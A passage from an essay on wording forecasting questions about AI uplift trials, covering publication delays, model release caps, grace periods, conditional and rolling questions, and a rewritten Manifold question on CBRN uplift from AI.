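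Suppose forecasters had been asked, "Will METR's second trial find that AI speeds developers up?" The estimates support resolving the question YES, but the intervals support NO if it requires statistical significance, and METR's warning is an argument for annulling the question. Naming the study would have settled which experiment counted, but not how to resolve the question if the researchers considered their result unreliable.

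The change from +19% to −18% among returning developers also doesn't measure progress in AI alone. The tools had improved, but the pay and the choice of tasks had also changed, and only some of the original developers came back. METR is therefore considering other designs, including shorter experiments with higher pay and assigning each developer to work with or without AI throughout. The second design would prevent people from holding back individual tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join.

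METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November, describes a pilot that avoids the problem by giving everyone AI. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. They all had eight hours of active working time to make the same program, which fine-tunes an AI model, run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight:

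8 / 4.4 ≈ 1.8

Because everyone had the same task, nobody could hold back the work that suited AI best. But the 1.8 measures a newer model's advantage over an older one, not uplift over the internet. A biology trial with this design could show that a new model was more helpful than o3 without showing whether either was better than a search engine. The company would also have to keep the old model available.

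Active Site may be able to recruit a control group more easily than METR. Its participants are beginners, so they don't have to give up a familiar way of doing laboratory work, and it pays them by the hour. In the 2025 trial, 12 of the 76 people without AI left early or missed too many sessions, as did 13 of the 77 with it. But four people in the control group admitted to using AI occasionally, according to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, and over the eight weeks the group became more convinced that AI would have helped. If more applicants already believe this when they apply, Active Site could start losing the same kind of people METR did.

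## Ways to write questions that allow for delay and new models

A question writer can prevent most of the failures in the earlier cases by adding a sentence or two, but the right wording depends on which answer the fault makes more likely. A late study tends to produce a NO, while a mistaken version or a loosely applied definition can produce a YES that the evidence does not support.

In one 2026 case, whether a government restriction counted towards a forecast depended only on whether it came before or after the model's release. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public about once a month. Between 19 May and 10 June, the panel estimated when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030. On 12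 June, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains that the suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

| Case | What did not line up | Where the fault pushed |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold's June 2025 question on pandemic agents | Publication date: two trials appeared about eight months after the deadline | NO, or annulment if no other report had counted |
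| Active Site's trial, used for a question about GPT-5 | Model: GPT-5 was available for 12 of 39 sessions and has no separate result | NO |
| The uplift trial for Claude Opus 4.5 | Version: participants used an earlier snapshot without safeguards | YES, if the resolver missed the difference |
| The survey question on OpenAI's CBRN rating | Definition: OpenAI replaced the category before the deadline | Annulment, going by the wording, though the resolver chose YES |
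| The best score on RE-Bench | Model: nobody had tested two of the leading ones | Too low a score, which means NO for a question with a threshold |
| Matching the best team of virologists | Release date: o3 reached the level three months before the forecasts came out | YES, before readers saw the forecasts |
| LEAP's question on restricted releases | Order of dates: the government acted three days after the release | NO for that event |

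Delays and missing tests usually push questions towards NO because only a YES needs evidence. Most AI questions ask whether some development will occur by some date. *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, covers 45 yes-or-no questions, and 41 have this form.

### Giving the evidence more time

The simplest repair is a grace period:

> The model must be available by 31 December 2027. Evidence that appears by 31 December 2028 counts.

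Known publication lags give a rough guide to how long the grace period should be. Six months would barely have been enough for Active Site's trial and was probably too short for the Scale AI and SecureBio study, so twelve months is a sensible minimum when testing ends before the deadline. If a model comes out in the last week before the deadline and nobody has started recruiting, the grace period has to cover the whole trial.

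Platform rules allow for publication delay. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* describe the listed resolution date as often just a guess, and it is not binding. Questions about when something will happen allow for delay almost automatically, because forecasters predict the date on which the criteria are met, and Metaculus may award the points later, once the evidence is conclusive. The writer only has to tie the criteria to the model or the test rather than to the paper.

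A grace period has a side effect, though. A study that appears in November 2028 could have used a model from June 2028, and would then say nothing about what was possible in 2027. One way to keep it out is to count studies by testing date:

> A study counts if its testing ended by 31 December 2027 and its results appear by 31 December 2028.

Question writers have to specify which date they mean. LEAP has a question about the share of US ride-hailing trips that driverless cars will provide in 2027. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) says the question will resolve from "data with a cutoff date of Jan 1, 2028". That could mean data on trips up to that day or reports available by that day. Under the second reading, the last months of 2027 would be missing, because companies cannot publish complete figures for the year before it ends.

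The main problem with a testing-date rule is that most papers don't state the date, so the question needs a default, such as "if the researchers have not stated when testing ended, the publication date counts". This excludes some studies that finished testing before the deadline, which makes NO slightly more likely, but the resolver doesn't have to guess.

A testing-date rule can also be too strict. Suppose the Manifold question on pandemic agents had been about laboratory skills, with the same deadline of 30 June 2025 and an extra year for publication. Active Site's results would have appeared in time, but the trial would not have counted because its testing ran until 22 August, even though the models it started with were all available before the deadline. If a question is about what models can do, the deadline should apply to when the models became available rather than when they were tested.

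### Fixing the model

A cap on the release date does this:

> Only results for models released by 31 December 2027 count. Testing may take place later.

Counting only results on models released by a set date, with a grace period for publication, is probably the best general fix for a question about capability. Researchers get time to test the last models of the period, and results on newer models can't count by accident. But study participants in 2028 will still have had more practice with AI.

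"Released" needs a definition. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and the public lost access to Fable 5 soon after its launch. One workable rule counts a model from the first day anyone outside the company could use it, even if access later ended. The writer can also include unreleased models. Manifold's *Will AI be able to provide an end-to-end plan for bioweapons production* does this, and internal experiments with a private model are enough for it to resolve YES. When a commenter doubted that a company would announce such a result in anything but vague terms, the question's creator replied that a vague statement would not be enough, but that a report of rigorous experiments probably would. Including private models brings the question closer to what AI can do, but it also makes the answer depend on what companies disclose.

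A cap also needs a rule for trials that mix older and newer models. Active Site's participants, for example, had a model released after a cap of 30 June 2025 in 31% of their sessions. The question could limit the share of such sessions. A limit of 10% would exclude this trial, while a limit of one third would admit it. A better rule would treat null and positive results differently. A null result can support a NO, as Active Site's did for the earlier models, but a positive result should count only if the researchers report it separately for the older models.

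#### One named model

> Will a study published by 31 December 2027 show that Claude Fable 5.1, as the public could use it in September 2026, gives novices uplift on laboratory tasks?

This wording specifies which model the question is about and, in this example, which of the three possible readings of the name applies. It suits decisions about one product, such as whether a company should keep a safeguard.

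The obvious objection is that nobody may ever test the model. Trials are rare, and successors can arrive within three months, so researchers who start late will probably choose something newer. The question then resolves NO for lack of evidence, or the resolver annuls it. A list of models helps. If each of five models had a 20% chance of being tested, independently of the others, the chance that researchers would test at least one is:

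1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

The true figure would be lower because a single trial often covers several models, so the chances are not independent. Listing five models also makes a YES less useful to someone who has to decide about a particular one, because it would show only that at least one of the five gives uplift.

#### The best model on a given date

> The question is about whichever model released by 31 December 2027 has the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, as listed on 31 January 2028.

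If a question uses an index to identify the "best" model, its writer does not have to guess in 2026 what the leading model of 2027 will be called. The index also prevents arguments about what "best" means, although it does not measure uplift.

Asking about the highest-scoring model works well for benchmarks, and LEAP uses a version of this design to ask about the highest score on FrontierMath. It is the riskiest design for human trials, because the question depends on a single model that nobody can name in advance and that researchers may not test. Asking about "any of the five highest-scoring models" instead keeps the question close to the frontier and makes a relevant trial more likely.

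If the question is about the highest uplift anyone has measured, the writer should say so in the title. "What will be the highest published uplift ratio for a model released by 31 December 2027?" can be answered once one trial is published, while "How much uplift will the best model give?" may never have an answer.

### Fixing the study

Many of these problems disappear if the question is about a study that already exists or is under way:

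> In the first public report on Active Site's autumn 2026 round, what percentage of the AI group will have completed cell culture?

If the report never appears, the resolver annuls the question. Social scientists already make forecasts of this kind on the Social Science Prediction Platform, which scores predictions of study results when the researchers report back. To appear in its ranking by average error, a forecaster needs at least ten numerical forecasts with reported results, from at least five studies. Uplift research produces so few trials that a forecaster might need years to qualify.

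The words "first public report" specify which figure counts. Anthropic later gave a lower uplift figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a question without this phrase could have resolved on either figure. The writer should also say what happens if the researchers distrust their own result, as METR did with its second trial of software developers. Annulling the question is reasonable in that case, but only if the report contains the researchers' warning. Otherwise forecasters with a losing position will look for reasons to call any study unreliable.

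Participants and staff may know how a trial is going long before the public does, so the closing date matters too. Metaculus advises writers to have a question close retroactively, before the process begins, if the outcome does not depend on when the process takes place. For a named trial, that means counting only forecasts made before testing started. Retroactive closing would distort a question about whether something happens by a deadline, because the timing affects the answer, and Metaculus ignores retroactive closing clauses in such questions.

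A study-specific question covers only the models in that study. If no suitable study exists yet, the writer can make the question conditional on one:

> If a randomised trial of a model released in 2027 appears by 31 December 2028, will it find that people with AI succeed significantly more often than people without it? If no such trial appears, the resolver annuls the question.

This separates two things that the usual wording combines:

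P(a trial appears and finds uplift) = P(a trial appears) × P(it finds uplift, if it appears)

A forecast of 15% on the combined question could come from someone who thinks a trial is unlikely but would probably find uplift (25% × 60%), or from someone who is sure a trial will happen but expects it to find none (100% × 15%). Only separate questions can show that the first person is worried about the models and the second is not.

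Metaculus has a format for conditional questions, the conditional pair, which links two existing questions. If the condition turns out to be false, the site annuls the forecast that depended on it. Outside that format, Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* advises against using a link to make one question depend on another, because forecasters may not read the linked question's criteria. Question writers should therefore write out the condition in full.

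Annulment wastes forecasters' work, so they may put little effort into a condition they think is unlikely. Metaculus also warns that if a question has a clear way to resolve YES but none to resolve NO, the only realistic results are YES and annulment, which biases the forecasts. The sample above avoids this problem because a trial without a significant difference gives a clear NO.

### Asking the same question again

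A rolling question accepts that any one answer will go out of date:

> A new round of this question opens each January: will a trial published in that calendar year find that a model released in the previous one gives novices uplift?

LEAP is the closest real example. The Institute launched it in June 2025 and intends to run it for about three years. Murphy and colleagues distinguish between one-off questions, which respond to events, and recurring questions, which they plan to repeat every year to see how experts' views change.

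The interval between rounds of uplift questions should follow the pace of the trials. A quarterly question would usually be annulled for lack of a new trial, even though an annual round skips about four generations of a model family that gets a successor every twelve weeks. Even if researchers ran trials twice a year, as Luca Righetti proposes, two rounds a year would be enough.

Repeated questions can tire forecasters and divide their attention. In LEAP, the number of experts who completed the survey fell by 23% from the first round to the second, and by another 4% from the second to the third. The large early drop suggests that many people decided after one survey not to continue. Three rounds are too few to show how participation will change over three years, and Murphy and colleagues list dropouts as a risk to the project. Each survey takes an expert a median of 44 minutes, for which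 the Institute pays about $167.

Public platforms rarely pay people for routine forecasts, so a long series of questions may attract a few forecasters at first and fewer each time. It helps to put several years on one page, which Metaculus calls a question group. Forecasters can then see at a glance whether their answers for different years are consistent. The other solution is a small fixed panel, which costs money.

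Each round also needs its own baseline figures. LEAP's third survey told respondents that generative AI assisted with 2% of US work hours. A later version of the same research put the figure between 1.6% and 6.6%. If the next round gives the midpoint, 4.1%, forecasts may rise only because the baseline did. Forecasts may also shift because the wording has improved, which Murphy and colleagues count among the advantages of repetition. To keep the series comparable, organisers can ask half of the panel the old version of the question for one round.

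### When a category changes its name

A question about a company's risk rating can deal with a new framework in two ways. The first is to freeze the definition:

> "High" has the meaning given in OpenAI's framework of 15 April 2025, even if OpenAI later replaces it.

LEAP's FrontierMath question covers the problems that existed in April 2025 and excludes the harder tier that Epoch AI was adding at the time. If Epoch AI changes the older problems, the Institute will pay for a test on the original set. If that is impossible, or if nobody has published a score in the year before the resolution date, it will resolve the question with the help of at least three outside experts.

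Freezing a question's definitions keeps its meaning stable, but whoever resolves it then has to apply a text that its author no longer uses. Rerunning old benchmark problems is fairly easy, but judging whether a model meets an abandoned definition of "High" is much harder. Zvi Mowshowitz's market on OpenAI's 2023 thresholds was still open in April 2026.

The alternative is to follow the category:

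> If OpenAI renames or replaces the category, this question uses the new category that covers help for novices with biological weapons. A model counts as High even if OpenAI treats it that way only as a precaution.

This is easy to apply, and the last sentence would have removed most of the doubt about the survey's CBRN question. LEAP has a similar rule for employment data. If the figures for an occupation disappear, it will use the closest parent category. But a parent category can be too broad for questions about uplift. If a company merged its biological category into a general one for all weapons, a model that helped only with radiological weapons could resolve a question about biology.

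If a question has neither rule, the platform's defaults apply. Metaculus replaces a defunct or inadequate source with "a functional equivalent" unless the question forbids it. It also assumes that a question is about the true answer rather than what a particular source reports, unless the author stresses otherwise. These defaults would have favoured resolving the CBRN question by whether a model had actually crossed the threshold, although the text was about what OpenAI reported.

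Question writers can't foresee every change. *Systematizing Epistemics*, a post on LessWrong, contrasts writing the details in advance with stating general principles and a procedure for deciding the details later. A 2016 bet on meat grown from animal cells had no such procedure. By late 2021 it was unclear what "restaurant" or "regularly sell" meant, and an arbiter had to settle it, according to *Types of specification problems in forecasting*. For a question that runs for several years, it is sensible to define the most important terms in advance and name the person or panel who will decide the rest.

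### The cost of waiting for a score

Most of these designs delay the resolution. Forecasters who learn two years late that they were wrong have less reason to keep their forecasts up to date in the meantime. On a prediction market, the wait also affects the price. Suppose a trader is certain that a question will resolve YES, and a share that will pay 100 costs 90. The profit is 11%, which is attractive if the money arrives next month. If it arrives in two years, the annual return is:

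√(100/90) − 1 ≈ 5.4%

A trader with better uses for the money will leave the price at 90, although the outcome is certain.

A platform may also close before a question can be resolved. One platform, run for the think tank RAND, had questions about mirror biology, the study of organisms built from mirror-image molecules, with a deadline of 31 December 2030. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* page listed 1 July 2026 as their end date. The platform has since shut down. The initiative's archive records 409 published questions, of which 298 have scores. Some of the other 111 may have been annulled for reasons unrelated to the shutdown, but a forecaster on a long question has to allow for the possibility that nobody will resolve it.

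Forecasters can get feedback earlier if a question resolves provisionally. Metaculus allows a question to resolve on initial results and to resolve again if the final results differ. An uplift question could resolve NO at the deadline and change to YES if evidence appeared during the grace period, though people might treat the provisional NO as final.

LEAP has another method for questions without good data. On the resolution date, its panellists estimate the current true value, and the Institute scores the earlier forecasts against those estimates. This is quick, but for uplift it would measure whether forecasters had predicted expert opinion, and the experts could all be wrong without anyone knowing until someone ran a trial.

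A third possibility is to add a companion question that can be answered early, such as whether a trial of a given size will have begun by the deadline. Forecasters then get a score on time, and everyone learns from the answer whether the main question is likely to resolve at all.

### A rewrite of one question

The Manifold market *Will AI provide significant uplift to CBRN threat creation* is about people with a high-school education and the period up to 2030. In one copy it stood at 70%, with six traders. It resolves YES if any of five things happens by 31 December 2029:

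- A listed institute, the industry's Frontier Model Forum or the *International AI Safety Report* explicitly states that AI has materially lowered the barriers for non-experts.
- A peer-reviewed study with government involvement, or an official exercise by government contractors, demonstrates the effect for people with a high-school education.
- A peer-reviewed study in a leading venue shows extensive evidence of uplift from at least two models. A study in a lesser venue also counts if someone replicates it well within two years.
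- Investigators or courts conclude that AI materially helped someone without scientific education after high school in an attack or a foiled attempt.
- New regulations or export controls cite the risk from non-experts as a justification.

#### What goes wrong with the dates and names

Peer review has to be complete by the deadline. In Iacono's audit, the newest models in journal articles were about eleven months older than those in preprints. The delay from peer review alone could easily make a trial that ended in early 2029 miss the deadline. Results from companies' own trials appear fastest, but they fit none of the five routes unless a listed body repeats their conclusion.

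The two-year window for replication also conflicts with the deadline. Under the third route, a study published in July 2029 could be replicated as late as July 2031, but the opening line requires everything to happen by the end of 2029. Only studies published by the end of 2027 are sure to get the full two years.

Official sources also lag behind events. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) came out in February. If later editions keep to that schedule, the last one before the deadline will appear in early 2029, and most of that year's evidence will not appear until the 2030 edition. Court cases can take even longer. For example, police could foil an attack in 2029, but a court might not describe the role of AI until 2031.

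The criteria don't specify a model or the state of its safeguards. A study of a 2025 model could resolve the question in 2029, and it is unclear whether a version never released to the public would count. The criteria also define participants in three ways, as people with a high-school education, as "non-experts", and as people with no scientific education after high school. Biology undergraduates might meet the first two definitions but not the third.

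Two of the institutes have new names. The question lists the "UK Frontier AI Safety Institute", but its background section uses the current name, the UK AI Security Institute. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. It is still clear which bodies the creator meant, so the outdated names are harmless for now, but they would cause problems if a later reorganisation split the institutes' work between several agencies.

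These faults mostly push towards NO. The last route pushes towards YES, because a government can regulate a danger that nobody has demonstrated.

#### A repaired version

The creator offers to update the criteria, but a change to an open question is unfair to people who have already traded. With six traders, opening a new question would do little harm. It could read:

> **Will a trial show that AI models released by 31 December 2029 give people without scientific training significant uplift on tasks relevant to CBRN weapons?** Forecasting closes on 31 December 2029. A model counts if anyone outside the company could use it by that date, even if it is tested later. The question is about models with their safety classifiers off, and a version without trained refusals also counts. A trial with the classifiers on can support YES but not NO. The trial must randomly assign people with no education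 in science or engineering after high school to work with or without AI. A public report, which can be a preprint or company report, must appear by 31 December 2030. If the full report is confidential, a public summary counts if it comes from the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or a body that takes over their testing work. The question resolves YES if the AI group succeeded at least 1.5 times as often as the control group in the trial's main analysis, and the difference is statistically significant at the 5% level. If participants also had models from after 2029, the report must show this for the earlier models alone. The question resolves NO if no trial meets this standard and at least one trial, with 100 or more people in each group, tested a model first released in 2029 with its classifiers off. Otherwise, the resolver annuls the question.

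The rules for YES and NO deliberately differ. Uplift from an old or safeguarded model is enough for a YES, but a NO requires results from a recent model with no safeguards blocking its answers.

The figure of 1.5 is a placeholder, and someone with a different view of what is significant can change it without changing the dates. The minimum size needs more care, because a trial's chance of detecting uplift depends on how many of the control group succeed. If 20% succeed, a trial with 100 people per group has a nearly 90% chance of detecting a doubling. If 6.6% succeed, as Active Site found for its core sequence, the chance is only about one in three. A NO on a very difficult task would therefore be weak evidence against real uplift.

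The new question is narrower than the old one, so the 70% does not apply to it. Official statements, criminal cases and regulations are worth forecasting, but each has its own delays and belongs in a separate question. The new text is also longer, and some forecasters will read only the title. Metaculus recommends moving minor details into fine print, but the cap, the safeguards and the annulment rule should stay at the top.

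#### Two invented outcomes

Forecasters can read even a carefully worded question in different ways. LEAP's organisers vetted their questions extensively, but still had to leave one about AI in schools out of their analysis because forecasters had interpreted it in opposite ways. Testing a draft question against invented outcomes can reveal such problems before anyone makes a forecast.

In the first outcome, a company releases a model called Alder 9 on 1 October 2029. Researchers test it from 14 January to 8 March 2030 with its classifiers off. Of 120 people with Alder 9, 48 complete the task, compared with 24 of 120 without it. The preprint appears on 2 September 2030 and the journal article in spring 2031.

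Under the old criteria, the question resolves NO on 31 December 2029 unless something else has triggered a YES. Adding a year for publication would not have helped, because the peer-reviewed version comes out after that extra year too. Under the new rules, the model meets the deadline, the preprint falls within the grace period, and the uplift ratio is 40%/20% = 2 (p < 0.001), so the question resolves YES in September 2030. A rule based on the testing date would have excluded this trial, since testing began two weeks after the deadline.

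In the second outcome, a peer-reviewed study from June 2029 tests Alder 6, a model from early 2028, with its public safeguards on and finds no uplift. Nobody tests a newer model. In September 2029, a government restricts exports of AI models and cites the danger that non-experts could use them to make biological weapons.

The old question resolves YES because of the export rule, although the only trial found no uplift. Under the new rules, the question can't resolve YES without a trial that found uplift, and it can't resolve NO because the trial used an older model with its safeguards on. The resolver therefore annuls it on 31 December 2030. Annulment is right because nobody has found out whether the models of 2029 could help, but it leaves every forecaster unscored after several years. A companion question, "Will a trial that satisfies the size, model and safeguard conditions of rule 6 appear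 by 31 December 2030?", would resolve NO on the same day, so they would still receive a score.
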